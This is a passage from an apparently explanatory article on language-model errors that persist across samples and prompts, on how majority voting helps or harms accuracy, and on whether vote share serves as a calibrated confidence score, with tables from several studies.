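| Probe trained on SciQ | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Semantic entropy's score for detecting errors fell from 0.88 to slightly below chance. Most of this drop follows from how the test sets were made. Self-consistent errors are by definition errors on which the samples agree, so their semantic entropy is close to zero. The samples disagree slightly on some correct answers, which makes those answers look less reliable than the errors.

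The other rows are more informative because those methods do not compare samples. P(True), which prompts the model to judge its own answer, also got worse. A probe is a small neural network trained on labelled examples to predict whether an answer is wrong from the model's internal values at the answer's last token. The probes lost the least accuracy, but they still lost some, which suggests that these errors also look more like correct answers in the model's internal values.

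### Errors that survive rewording

Repeating a question can't reveal a self-consistent error, but changing the prompt might. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) tested this in *Rethinking Hallucinations* on multiple-choice questions by shuffling the options, shuffling the worked examples or paraphrasing the text. For each question, they computed the probability that two randomly chosen versions of the prompt lead to the same answer. They called the answer "prompt-agnostic" if this probability was at least 0.8 and treated it as random otherwise.

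One question concerned a pregnant woman who might have Lyme disease. Llama 3 8B changed its answer when the options changed order. The version trained to follow instructions kept choosing tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy. A doctor who tried several versions of the prompt would notice that the first model was unreliable, but would see the second give the same answer each time.

Models with similar accuracy can differ in how often their answers change with the prompt. Llama 2 13B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct both scored about 35% on Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, but changing the prompt altered Llama 2's answer on 61% of the questions and Llama 3's on 31%. Most errors on TruthfulQA, which tests common false beliefs, persisted across prompts, while errors on Med-HALT were more often random. All 16 models in the study date from 2024 or earlier.

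Ganesh and colleagues conclude that error-detection methods "detect consistency, not correctness". They tested four such methods on three sets of questions. Average scores differed significantly between consistent and inconsistent answers in 11 of the 12 combinations of method and question set, but between correct and wrong answers in only six. The conclusion is somewhat too strong, since half the combinations did show a difference between correct and wrong answers. The researchers also compared only averages for each model, which can hide how well a score works on single answers.

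Other researchers use different names for the same distinction. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) calls repeated errors "stubborn" and scattered ones "transient". In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), a "confabulation" is an error that recurs however the question is worded, whereas Ganesh and colleagues note that others use the word for random errors. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* also argues that if rewording a question produces the correct answer, the model already had the relevant knowledge. A vote across several wordings might recover the correct answer, but only if it is the most common one.

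Newer and much stronger models also repeat errors across prompts. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on exam questions for financial professionals and on calculations from financial tables. They altered each question in up to ten ways, such as reordering the options, translating the text or adding irrelevant information, with three versions of each alteration. They scored agreement among the answers from 0 to 1 and counted a score of at least 0.8 as consistent.

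| Answers | Correct | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Inconsistent | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |

Sixty percent of all errors were consistent, and in 78% of those, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version. Consistent answers were still wrong far less often than inconsistent ones, as the last column shows. Most errors were consistent only because 90% of all answers were. A company that accepted only consistent answers would reduce its error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%.

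Requiring more agreement barely reduced the share of answers that were both consistent and wrong. When Zhang and colleagues raised the agreement threshold from 0.8 to 1, that share fell only from 5.24% to 5.05% of all answers.

### A second model as a check

If different models repeat different errors, one model could catch another's. Tan and colleagues looked at the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them. They therefore built a cross-model probe, which works as follows:

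1. The first model answers the question.
2. A second model, the verifier, reads the question and the answer but writes nothing.
3. One probe predicts from the first model's internal values whether the answer is wrong, and another does so from the verifier's.
4. The system combines the two predictions.

The combined score is:

error score = (1 − λ) × score from the first model + λ × score from the verifier

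Tan and colleagues chose the λ between 0 and 1 that worked best on labelled questions. With Qwen2.5-14B as the verifier, the AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B's self-consistent errors on SciQ rose from 0.79 to 0.87. With probes trained on TriviaQA instead, it rose from 0.73 to 0.83.

Part of the improvement may come from using a larger model rather than from combining two. For answers by Qwen2.5-7B, the model's own probe had an AUROC of 0.825, while a probe on Llama 3.1 70B reached 0.874 alone and 0.879 when the two were combined. With Qwen2.5-72B as the verifier, the best λ was 1, which gives the first model's probe no weight. Combining helped more when the verifier was small. Llama 3.2 3B reached 0.813 alone and 0.845 in combination.

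The method needs labelled answers and access to the internal values of both models, so outside users can't apply it to most commercial systems. It also can't provide a better answer, only flag a suspicious one.

The low overlap of 9.6% may not hold for other models and questions. Zhang and colleagues compared GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,264 items that both had answered. Both models were wrong on 282 items, compared with about 45 expected if their errors were independent. On 159 of the 282, both were also consistent. Zhang and colleagues report that 159 is 3.5 times the expected number, but the 45 includes shared errors of any kind, so it should be compared with all 282, which gives a ratio of 6.3. If the two models made about equally many errors, each made about 440, and each was wrong on nearly two-thirds of the items the other got wrong.

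Some of this overlap arises because both models find the same questions hard. Most of the financial questions were also multiple-choice, which leaves few wrong answers to choose from, while a trivia question can have thousands. Many items are versions of the same question, so the item counts overstate the evidence. Still, a system that relies on a second model needs to be tested for how often the two models are wrong together on the kind of question it handles.

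### How voting can harm most questions and raise the average

A wrong answer can win the vote more often on hard questions. Bahuguna drew 64 samples per question from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B on the 198 graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond. For each question, he compared the chance that one sample is correct with the chance that a vote among 64 is correct.

| Model | Average accuracy, one sample | Average accuracy, vote | Questions on which voting lowered accuracy | Largest loss on a question | Largest gain on a question |
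|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.2% | 36.9% | 56.6% | 47 points | 66 points |
| Llama 3 8B | 27.3% | 31.3% | 65.7% | 46 points | 70 points |

Voting lowered accuracy on most questions, yet average accuracy rose for both models. Ten invented questions show how this can happen. On six of them, the model gives the correct answer 10% of the time and one wrong answer much more often. On the other four, it is correct 70% of the time. The average accuracy of a single sample is therefore 34%. With many samples, the vote is almost never right on the first six and almost always right on the other four, so average accuracy rises to about 40%. Voting lowers accuracy by about 10 points on each of the six questions but raises it by about 30 points on each of the four.

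Counting harmed questions exaggerates the damage because it gives every loss the same weight. A question on which accuracy falls from 2% to zero counts as much as one on which it falls by 47 points. Voting also raises accuracy whenever the correct answer has a probability above one half, so on the harmed questions a single sample would also have been wrong more often than right.

The harm rate may reflect little more than how often the vote is wrong. When the model's most common answer is wrong, a large vote does worse than a single sample unless the model never gives the correct answer. The vote was wrong on about 63% of questions for Qwen and 69% for Llama, and the harm rates were similar, at 57% and 66%.

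The rise in average accuracy also needs some caution. Bahuguna formed his hypotheses on 47 of the questions and tested them on the other 151, with thresholds fixed in advance. On those 151, the harm rates were 60.3% for Qwen and 65.6% for Llama, well above the 33% threshold. But Qwen's average accuracy did not rise, at 31.82% with one sample and 31.79% with the vote. Llama's rose from 25.2% to 30.5%, although its accuracy with one sample was no better than guessing among four options.

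### Why high agreement did not identify safe questions

A system could avoid this harm if it could identify which questions were safe to vote on. Bahuguna grouped the questions by the vote share of the winning answer and measured how often that answer was correct.

| Vote share of the winner | Qwen2.5-7B: questions | Qwen2.5-7B: winner correct | Llama 3 8B: questions | Llama 3 8B: winner correct |
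|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 56 | 33.9% | 79 | 30.4% |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 83 | 27.7% | 84 | 33.3% |
| 0.75 to 1.00 | 59 | 52.5% | 35 | 28.6% |

Qwen's winning answer was correct more often when its share was above 0.75 than when it was lower, but it was still wrong almost half the time. For Llama, high agreement made no visible difference. Its highest-agreement group contains only 35 questions, and ten correct answers out of 35 are compatible with a true rate of about 16% to 45%, so the table does not show that Llama's accuracy falls as agreement rises.

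Bahuguna does not explain why choosing by agreement fails and calls this the largest open question in the paper. GPQA's design may contribute, since its wrong options are meant to be plausible and many of the sampled answers may be the same wrong option.

Bahuguna also built a gate that drew eight samples and returned their most common answer if at least six agreed. Otherwise, it returned the most common answer among 64 samples. With the gate, accuracy was 36.8% for Qwen and 31.2% for Llama, each about 0.1 percentage points lower than when every question went to a vote among 64. Bahuguna tried 22 combinations of sample size and agreement threshold, and none was meaningfully better than always using the full vote.

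This result was almost inevitable, so it is weak evidence about agreement as a signal. If six of eight samples agree, a vote among 64 will usually return the same answer, whether or not it is right. The gate could only switch between a small vote and a large one, so it had no way to reject a popular wrong answer. Its main benefit was that it used fewer samples than the full vote, 37% fewer for Qwen and 29% fewer for Llama.

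A second gate measured the model's average uncertainty per token and did no better. The chains averaged about 600 tokens and the answer was only one of them, so the average mostly reflected how predictable the prose was. With an answer key, choosing the best vote size for each question would have raised Qwen's accuracy to 48.6%. That figure is inflated because it comes from using the same samples to choose the size and to test the choice. Bahuguna estimates the real potential gain over a single sample at 10 to 12 points.

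A workshop at the COLM 2026 conference accepted the first version of this paper, which contained the harm rates, the average accuracies, the tests on the 151 questions and both gates. Reviewers did not see the corrected estimate of the potential gain or the revised explanation of why the gates failed. Bahuguna originally attributed both failures to confidence that does not indicate correctness, but has withdrawn that explanation.

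### Wrong answers that win narrowly

Some harmful votes have causes other than a settled error. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* compares a vote among five samples with the greedy answer for two very small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B. The researchers ran each model at normal precision and in a compressed form that stores each parameter in four bits, on 200 questions from GSM8K and 200 from MATH-500.

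Depending on the model and the question set, the vote corrected a wrong greedy answer on 4% to 12.5% of questions and replaced a correct one with a wrong one on 3% to 10.5%. It raised accuracy by 1.5 to 7 points in seven of the eight cases. In the eighth, the compressed Qwen model on MATH-500, accuracy fell from 12.5% to 9.5% because the vote replaced 14 correct answers and corrected eight wrong ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

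In 80% to 90% of the cases where the vote replaced a correct answer, the winning answer had at most two of the five votes. In 42% to 67% of these cases, the correct answer was among the five samples. Suppose the samples are 12, 12, 15, 18 and 20, and the correct answer is 15. The answer 12 wins with two votes, but two votes are weak evidence that 12 is the model's most likely answer, and another five samples might well produce a different winner.

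When an answer wins narrowly, its vote share is low, and the system can respond by drawing more samples or keeping the greedy answer. More samples help only if the correct answer is the one the model is most likely to give. A settled error has a high vote share, so a check for low vote share misses it and a different remedy is needed.

Compression made narrow wins more common. The winning answer's average share of the vote fell from 42% to 35% for Qwen and from 58% to 48% for Gemma. The researchers sampled each case only once, so they report an association and do not claim that compression caused the extra harm. All results are for models with at most a billion parameters and votes among five sampled answers.

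### Correcting a wrong vote

When a vote picks a wrong answer, a system can either choose another of its samples or generate a new answer. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* tested how much each approach can achieve, using 150 problems from five mathematics competitions held in 2025 and 2026. Three open reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1 8B, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B) each answered every problem 16 times.

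The vote was right on 78.4% of questions, and at least one of the 16 samples was right on 87.7%. When the vote was wrong, the correct answer was among the samples 43% of the time (95% interval 32% to 56%). Even a perfect method for choosing among the samples would therefore have corrected fewer than half of the vote's errors.

The researchers then tried three ways to produce a new answer:

- **More reasoning:** the same model answers the problem eight more times.
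- **Executed programs:** the model writes eight programs that compute the answer, and a computer runs them.
- **A second model:** one of the other two models answers the problem eight times.

The new answer replaced the one chosen by the vote only if at least five of the eight attempts agreed on it. The researchers also tested stricter requirements of six, seven and eight. The table shows the change in overall accuracy, in percentage points.

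| Method | 5 of 8 agree | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More reasoning | +0.7 | +0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Executed programs | +2.1 | +2.6 | +2.5 | +1.7 |
| Second model, more accurate than the first | +8.6 | +5.0 | +3.2 | +0.3 |
| Second model, less accurate than the first | −1.2 | −0.7 | +0.2 | +0.5 |

More reasoning hardly helped because the extra attempts came from the same model with the same probabilities. When the original vote was wrong, eight more attempts failed to produce five matching answers in 65% of cases, confirmed the wrong answer in 31%, and replaced it in fewer than 5%.

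Executed programs did better. When at least five of eight had to agree, they corrected 2.8 wrong answers and lost 0.7 correct ones per 100 cases. Requiring six of eight still corrected 2.6 and lost none. A program can carry out an exact calculation or try every possibility, so it may avoid mistakes that the model makes in its written reasoning, but the model must still translate the problem correctly. In a smaller test with gpt-oss-20b, running the programs raised accuracy by 3.3 points, while the model's predictions of what the same programs would print never replaced a voted answer. This suggests that execution itself helped, but the replacements came from only five problems.

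A more accurate second model made the most rescues, 9.0 per 100 cases when five of eight attempts agreed, but using that model alone would have been simpler. DeepSeek-R1 8B's own vote was 69.6% accurate. Corrections from Qwen3-30B raised this to 83.6%, but a vote among the same eight Qwen3-30B answers was 84.0% accurate without DeepSeek's 16 samples. A less accurate second model made more regressions than rescues at the two looser requirements, though the overall change was too small to distinguish from zero.

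Requiring more agreement did not always make a replacement more trustworthy. When the more accurate second model overrode the vote, it corrected an error in 84% of cases if seven of eight attempts agreed, but in only 54% if all eight did. The unanimous overrides came from only five different problems, so this drop may not mean much. The evidence on programs is also limited, because they replaced the vote unanimously on only eight problems. The results apply to competition mathematics, where a program can often compute the answer. A program that cannot look anything up would help little with factual questions, such as the date of someone's birthday.

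### Whether the gains carry over to factual questions

Most evidence for majority voting comes from mathematics. Gains on short factual questions may be smaller, because a model can't reach a recalled name by several independent lines of reasoning. When the model answers without reasoning first, greedy decoding often already returns the most probable answer, so voting improves little on it. Voting may still improve on a single random sample.

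How much voting improves accuracy depends on the facts that the model only half knows. Suppose a model always answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, always gives the same wrong answer to another 20, and on 20 more makes scattered guesses that are almost never right. Voting changes almost nothing on these 80 questions. If the model answers each of the remaining 20 correctly 60% of the time, a vote over many samples gets all 20 right, while a single sample gets 12 right on average. But if the model does this on only ten of them, and on each of the other ten gives the correct answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong name 60% of the time, the vote gets ten right, which is also the average for a single sample.

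The results are mixed and mostly indirect. In the original experiments by Wang and colleagues, PaLM-540B gained far less from voting on questions of everyday knowledge than on school mathematics. Chen and colleagues found a larger gain on TruthfulQA, but they had the model choose among its own answers instead of counting votes. The ranking program did better than the plain vote on PopQA, so the vote could be improved on, but this doesn't show whether the vote was better than a single sample.

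Voting raised the score of a newer model, Qwen3-8B, by 3.1 points in Oh and Lee's tests, but that is an average over six sets of questions that include mathematics as well as trivia. In their TruthfulQA tests, GPT-4.1 graded whether the chosen answer matched the reference and, under a separate prompt that told it to ignore truthfulness, whether the answer belonged to the most common group. A method can do well on the second measure and badly on the first, so correctness has to be measured separately from agreement.

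These results do not establish that the gains on mathematics carry over to factual recall in current models. A direct test would compare a single sampled answer, the greedy answer and the vote on recall questions alone. It would also need to report how many errors varied across samples and how many the model repeated, because users can spot only the first kind from the vote share.

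## Vote share as an estimate of the chance of being right

The vote share is a fair estimate of the winner's chance of being right if, for every share s, a fraction s of the winners with that share are correct:

P(winner is correct | winner has share s) = s

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) calls a model semantically calibrated if it meets this condition when answers with the same meaning are counted together.

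The condition covers only the answer with the most votes. If six of ten samples name Michio Sugeno and three name Kazuo Tanaka, the condition doesn't imply that Tanaka has a 30% chance of being correct. Nakkiran and colleagues also define a stronger property that covers every answer, but they do not expect it to hold in general. Measuring it would also take too much computation when there are many possible answers.

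The voting procedure does not guarantee that an answer's vote share matches its chance of being right. Suppose a model answers a set of yes-or-no questions and, on each one, gives one of the two answers 70% of the time. With many samples, the favoured answer's vote share is about 0.7 on every question. That share is calibrated if the favoured answer is correct on 70% of the questions, too low if it is correct on 90%, and too high if it is correct on 50%. The vote counts look the same in all three cases because voting does not check the answers against the correct ones.

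Calibration also depends on the set of questions. Suppose a set is half sums and half trivia, and every winner has a share of 0.7. If 90% of the winners are right on the sums and 50% on the trivia, the share is calibrated on the whole set but is 20 points too low on the sums and 20 points too high on the trivia. Calibration also depends on how the answers are grouped. In the BSkyB example, the three grouping rules gave winning shares of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6 for the same ten answers. The winner's share also tends to be too high in small samples, and the next section explains why.

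### How temperature changes agreement

Lowering the sampling temperature can raise the winning answer's vote share without changing which answer wins, because samples agree more at a low temperature. If a single token decides between two answers and the favoured one has a probability of 0.7 at temperature 1, its share in a large vote is about 0.84 at temperature 0.5 and 0.60 at temperature 2. The vote is equally accurate at all three temperatures, so at most one of them can give a calibrated share.

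When a model reasons before answering, temperature can also change which answer is most common, but in practice accuracy seems to change much less than agreement. The preprint *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) tested Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small model trained to predict world events from news articles. Some of the researchers worked for the company behind the model. They drew ten answers to each of 296 questions at ten temperatures from 0.2 to 2.0. As the temperature rose to about 1.6, the average share of the most common answer fell from 66% to 30%, while accuracy stayed near 37%. Accuracy fell only at higher temperatures. The confidence that the model stated in words stayed near 50%.

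At the lowest temperature, agreement was therefore 29 points above accuracy. This accuracy is for single answers, though, and the winners of a vote may have been right somewhat more often. The figures at the upper end of the temperature range also seem inconsistent. If all correct answers to a question fall into one group, their share can't exceed that of the largest group, so accuracy can't be 37% when agreement is 30%. Either the grouping split some correct answers, or agreement reached 30% only at a temperature where accuracy had already fallen below 37%.

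Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) measured the effect on calibration directly in a preprint, *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*. An activation oracle is a language model trained to read another model's internal values and describe them in words. In their test, the other model would hint at a secret word but never write it, and the oracle had to name the word. They used 20 secret words, with 300 prompts for each. For each prompt, they drew 20 answers, returned the most common one and used its share of the 20 as the confidence. The table shows results for two of their four oracles.

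| Temperature | Qwen3-8B: accuracy | Qwen3-8B: ECE | Qwen3.6-27B: accuracy | Qwen3.6-27B: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 41.9% | 0.334 | 23.3% | 0.479 |
| 0.5 | 42.4% | 0.193 | 23.1% | 0.327 |
| 0.7 | 41.4% | 0.097 | 23.0% | 0.218 |
| 1.0 | 40.2% | 0.057 | 22.5% | 0.147 |
| 1.5 | 36.7% | 0.083 | 20.6% | 0.103 |

Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 reduced the Qwen3-8B oracle's calibration error by more than 80% and its accuracy by less than two points. Its AUROC rose only from 0.78 to 0.83, so the temperature changed the size of the confidence scores more than their order. The best temperature was 1.0 for this oracle and 2.0 for the larger one.

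These results suggest tuning the temperature on a few questions with known answers. Torrielli and colleagues choose the temperature at which the average winning share matches the accuracy on those questions. For example, if winning answers are right 40% of the time and their average share is 0.75 at temperature 0.3, 0.50 at 0.7 and 0.41 at 1.0, they would choose 1.0. With five labelled secret words, this method brought the calibration error on the other words close to the lowest they had found at any temperature.

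Five words is more data than it sounds, because 300 prompts per word can supply up to 1,500 graded answers. The rule also matches only the average share to the average accuracy. If half the winning answers have a share of 0.9, the other half have 0.3, and 60% are right in each half, the average share equals the accuracy but every estimate is off by 30 points.

Torrielli and colleagues recommend a temperature of 1.0 when no labels are available, but in their results the worst calibration error among the four oracles was lower at 1.5 (0.131) than at 1.0 (0.177). Users of commercial models with a fixed temperature have to correct the vote share afterwards instead.

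### Why some models may be calibrated anyway

Temperature 1 has a special status because it leaves the model's learned probabilities unchanged. Nakkiran and colleagues, who work at Apple, argue that for some models these probabilities should already give calibrated shares. Their argument concerns base models, which have been through only the first stage of training, where a model learns to predict text. It runs as follows:

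1. Training lowers the model's loss, which is the average of −ln p(text) over the training text.
2. Suppose that whenever the model gives its favoured answer a probability of 70%, that answer is correct only 60% of the time. Multiplying the probability of every wording of that answer by 0.64 and rescaling would bring its total down to 60%. The part of the loss that depends on this split would then fall from 0.696 to 0.673.
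3. A miscalibrated model can therefore always lower its loss by an adjustment of this kind, while a calibrated model cannot.
4. Training finds any adjustment that lowers the loss and is easy to learn.
5. The adjustment is easy to learn if the model can predict, before writing the first token, how its answers will divide among the possible meanings.

The last step is needed because the model writes one token at a time. To make Paris a less likely answer, it must lower the probability of starting with "Paris" and also of starting with "It's", to the extent that "Paris" is likely to follow. This requires information about which answers the model is likely to give, but not about which answer is correct.

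Nakkiran and colleagues prove the third step in full. They assume the fourth, and prove only weaker claims for it and the fifth. The argument predicts that base models will be calibrated when they answer directly. It does not extend to models later trained with rewards for good responses, because that training does not minimise the same loss. It also does not cover chain-of-thought answers to hard problems, where the model usually can't predict its final answer until it has worked through the reasoning.

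The researchers tested these predictions in more than 650 combinations of model, answer style and question set. The models came from several open families and ranged from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from TriviaQA, SimpleQA, GSM8K and OpenMathInstruct-2, a set of mostly competition-level mathematics problems. The researchers drew 50 samples per question at temperature 1 and used another language model to group the free-text answers by meaning.

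| Model | Answer style | Winner's share compared with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Short answer or full sentence | Close to accuracy in nearly all tests |
| Base | Chain of thought | Too low on both mathematics sets |
| Instruction-tuned | Short answer or full sentence | Often wrong, usually too high |
| Instruction-tuned | Chain of thought | Too low on GSM8K, too high on OpenMathInstruct-2 |

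Base models that answered directly were well calibrated whatever their size, including models with fewer than a billion parameters. A small model is right less often, but its votes are correspondingly more divided.

Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B to find out which part of later training harms calibration. The first was the base model, the second had been trained to imitate good responses to instructions, and the third had also been through direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two responses. Only the third was badly calibrated. This fits the theory, because imitation uses the same kind of loss as the first stage of training and preference optimisation doesn't.

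The low shares under chain of thought follow from the way voting works. Suppose a model reaches the correct answer in 60% of its chains on every problem, and its mistakes are spread over many different answers. A vote over many chains is then right almost every time, but the winning share gives a confidence of only 0.6. Nakkiran and colleagues found this pattern on GSM8K, where the most common answer was almost always correct but had only a modest share of the votes.

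They also tested the fifth step by training a small add-on for each of five base models to predict, from the question alone, how the model's answers would divide. The five models and three answer styles gave 15 combinations on GSM8K. Calibration error was low where the add-on predicted well and high where it didn't. It predicted badly for the chain-of-thought combinations and for the smallest model answering in full sentences. The correlation therefore mostly reflects the difference between chain-of-thought and direct answers, which could affect calibration in other ways too.

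The theory also requires questions that resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues do not expect it to hold on TruthfulQA, which tests common false beliefs. If nine texts in ten repeat a myth, a model that predicts those texts perfectly will repeat the myth in 90% of its samples.

Most chat assistants have had further training that rewards good responses, and many reason before they answer. The theory therefore predicts calibration for few of the systems that people use.

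### Other ways to turn votes into a confidence score

Researchers had reported good calibration from agreement before this theory existed, and they did not all use the winner's share. Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency*, compared the share with two other measures. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consistency Boosts Calibration for Math Reasoning*, added two more:

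- **Gap:** the winner's share minus the runner-up's share.
- **Entropy score:** 1 minus the entropy of the answers, divided by its largest possible value for that number of distinct answers.
- **Distinct answers:** 1 minus the number of different answers divided by the number of samples.
- **Pairwise score:** for each rival, the winner's votes divided by the votes of the two together, with the results multiplied.

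The table applies these measures to three possible outcomes of ten samples. The winner has six votes in each.

| Votes | Share | Gap | Entropy score | Distinct answers | Pairwise score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 4 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 6, 3, 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.54 |

The measures differ in their ranking of the rows as well as their values. The gap and the entropy score are highest in the last row, where no rival has more than one vote, while the other two new measures are highest in the first row, where there is only one rival. None is a probability by construction, so each needs to be tested against known answers, just as the share does.

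Lyu and colleagues (AAAI 2025) drew 40 samples per question at temperature 0.4 from eleven models on nine sets of reasoning questions. The models are now several generations old. The table shows Brier scores for six of the models, where lower is better. The last column gives the best score among the other methods tested, which were stated confidence, token probability and P(True).

| Model | Share | Gap | Entropy score | Best other method |
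|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 0.151 | 0.159 | 0.175 | 0.179 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.221 | 0.207 | 0.205 | 0.271 |
| GPT-4 | 0.119 | 0.114 | 0.116 | 0.154 |
| Llama 70B | 0.154 | 0.165 | 0.182 | 0.252 |
| Olmo-7B | 0.202 | 0.223 | 0.240 | 0.514 |
| Olmo-7B, tuned on instructions and human feedback | 0.268 | 0.259 | 0.253 | 0.523 |

Agreement beat the alternatives for every model, but Lyu and colleagues tested only one alternative for some of them: stated confidence for GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, and token probability for the open models. Agreement also scored poorly in some cases where it won. For the fully tuned Olmo model, all three agreement measures had worse Brier scores than the 0.25 that comes from reporting 0.5 for every answer.

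Lyu and colleagues conclude that larger models are better calibrated and that written explanations improve the calibration of large models. Nakkiran and colleagues found that size had no effect on calibration in base models that answered directly, and that chain of thought made base models worse calibrated on mathematics. Part of the conflict comes from the measures, because the Brier score also improves when a model is right more often with high confidence, so a more accurate model can score better without being better calibrated. Temperature probably matters as well. Samples agree more at a temperature of 0.4 than at 1, which would raise the low vote shares that Nakkiran and colleagues saw with chain of thought.

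Wang, Song and colleagues drew 16 samples per question from open models on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems with numeric answers, and MathQA, a multiple-choice set. The table shows the expected calibration error for each measure.

| Model | GSM8K: distinct | GSM8K: share | GSM8K: pairwise | MathQA: distinct | MathQA: share | MathQA: pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.092 | 0.148 | 0.248 | 0.331 | 0.091 | 0.052 |
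| Mistral-7B Instruct | 0.125 | 0.163 | 0.253 | 0.374 | 0.114 | 0.065 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 0.136 | 0.173 | 0.238 | 0.143 | 0.080 | 0.143 |
| Mixtral 8×7B Instruct | 0.075 | 0.085 | 0.110 | 0.128 | 0.035 | 0.054 |

Counting distinct answers worked best on GSM8K but badly on MathQA, because its multiple-choice questions limit how many different answers can appear. With five options and 16 samples, the score can't fall below 0.69, even if every option gets votes.

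The table also gives some indication of whether the share was too high or too low. Because the pairwise score can never be higher than the share, its larger error for all four models on GSM8K suggests that the share was already too low there. On MathQA the pairwise score had a smaller error than the share for the two 7B models, so the share was probably too high for them. Both sets contain mathematics word problems, but MathQA offers only a few answer options, so wrong answers have fewer ways to differ than on GSM8K.

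### Mirror-Consistency

The measures above all work on samples that a model has already produced. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Mirror-Consistency*, changed how the model produces them. Their method draws answers one after another:

1. The model answers the question once.
2. It answers again, and the system compares the new answer with the most common answer so far.
3. If the two differ, the model examines the difference and writes a suggestion about what to check.
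4. The suggestion joins a checklist in the prompt for later answers.
5. After ten answers, the system returns the most common one, with its share as the confidence.

Producing ten answers takes up to 19 calls to the model, so the researchers compared the method with 20 independent samples. They tested calibration on GSM8K and on SVAMP, another set of school math problems, at temperature 0.4.

| Model and test | Accuracy: independent | Accuracy: Mirror | ECE: independent | ECE: Mirror |
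|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, GSM8K | 85.4% | 86.7% | 0.081 | 0.039 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, SVAMP | 84.5% | 86.1% | 0.044 | 0.042 |
| Qwen-turbo, GSM8K | 77.9% | 79.7% | 0.154 | 0.102 |
| Qwen-turbo, SVAMP | 79.1% | 83.0% | 0.196 | 0.103 |

Calibration improved most for Qwen-turbo, whose vote shares had been too high. Higher accuracy accounts for some of the improvement. On SVAMP, for example, accuracy rose by four points while the calibration error fell by nine, so the shares probably fell too. The checklist may have led the model to give up answers it would otherwise have repeated.

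Raising the temperature also lowers agreement and needs no checklist. Huang, Ma and colleagues kept the temperature fixed, so their results don't show whether reflection calibrates the vote share better than tuning the temperature would. The prompt also changes as the checklist grows, so an answer's share no longer estimates its probability under any single prompt. The model has to write the answers one at a time, whereas independent samples can be generated in parallel.

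### Why the share is sometimes too low and sometimes too high

The errors can go in opposite directions even within one study. In the preprint *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested panels of language model agents on five sets of questions. The agents either answered independently or communicated first, for example in a debate or by passing answers along a chain. The vote share was too low when independent agents answered GSM8K or TriviaQA, and too high when agents in a chain answered TruthfulQA.

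The average calibration errors over all five arrangements, which include both directions, were large. On GSM8K the error was 0.180, but the AUROC was 0.83, so the share still ranked right and wrong answers fairly well. On TruthfulQA the error was 0.252 and the AUROC 0.71. MMLU-Pro had a much smaller error, 0.117, but an AUROC of only 0.62, so the share would have been less useful for finding wrong answers there than on GSM8K.

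Whether the vote share underestimates or overestimates the chance of being right depends partly on how the wrong answers are distributed. The share tends to be too low when wrong answers differ from one another, as they can in arithmetic, and too high when many samples give the same wrong answer, such as a common myth or a plausible option.

How well vote share estimates the chance of being right also depends on the difficulty of the problems. In Nakkiran and colleagues' tests, the vote shares of instruction-tuned models understated that chance on school mathematics and overstated it on harder problems. The most common answer to the school problems may nearly always have been correct even when some chains went wrong, while on the harder problems a model's chains probably often agreed on the same wrong answer.

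The skill of the voters can reverse the direction without any change in the votes. Suppose five people independently label an image as a cat or a dog, both equally likely beforehand, and each person is right with probability p. The odds that the majority is right are then:

odds = (p ÷ (1 − p))^(votes for the winner − votes against it)

The table compares skilled voters with voters who do little better than guess.

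| Split | Vote share | Chance the winner is right if p = 0.7 | Chance the winner is right if p = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2 | 0.6 | 70% | 55% |
| 4 to 1 | 0.8 | 93% | 65% |
| 5 to 0 | 1.0 | 99% | 73% |

A vote share of 0.8 is 13 points below the chance of being right for the skilled voters and 15 points above it for the weak ones. Independent crowd workers with reasonable skill should therefore produce shares that are mostly too low. Samples from one model don't follow this formula because they tend to make the same mistakes, which pushes the share up. If one model repeats its mistakes more than another, their shares can be off by different amounts on the same questions.

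Communication can make the voters even less independent, because agents that copy an answer raise its share without making it more likely to be right. Huang, Li and colleagues attribute the high shares on TruthfulQA to this influence. But their main example compares independent agents on GSM8K with communicating agents on TruthfulQA, so the questions differ as well as the communication. Agents that never communicated could also agree on a common myth.

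The researchers also trained a program to estimate a panel's chance of being right. It used a network of the panel's agents, including who could see whose answers, which agents tended to be wrong together and which gave the same answer. The program's average AUROC was 0.836, compared with 0.728 for the vote share. The program also compared each panel with the same agents answering independently. This comparison should show the effect of communication most directly, but adding it raised the AUROC only from 0.813 to 0.819. Most of the improvement over the vote share therefore came from other information about the agents and their answers that a vote count omits.

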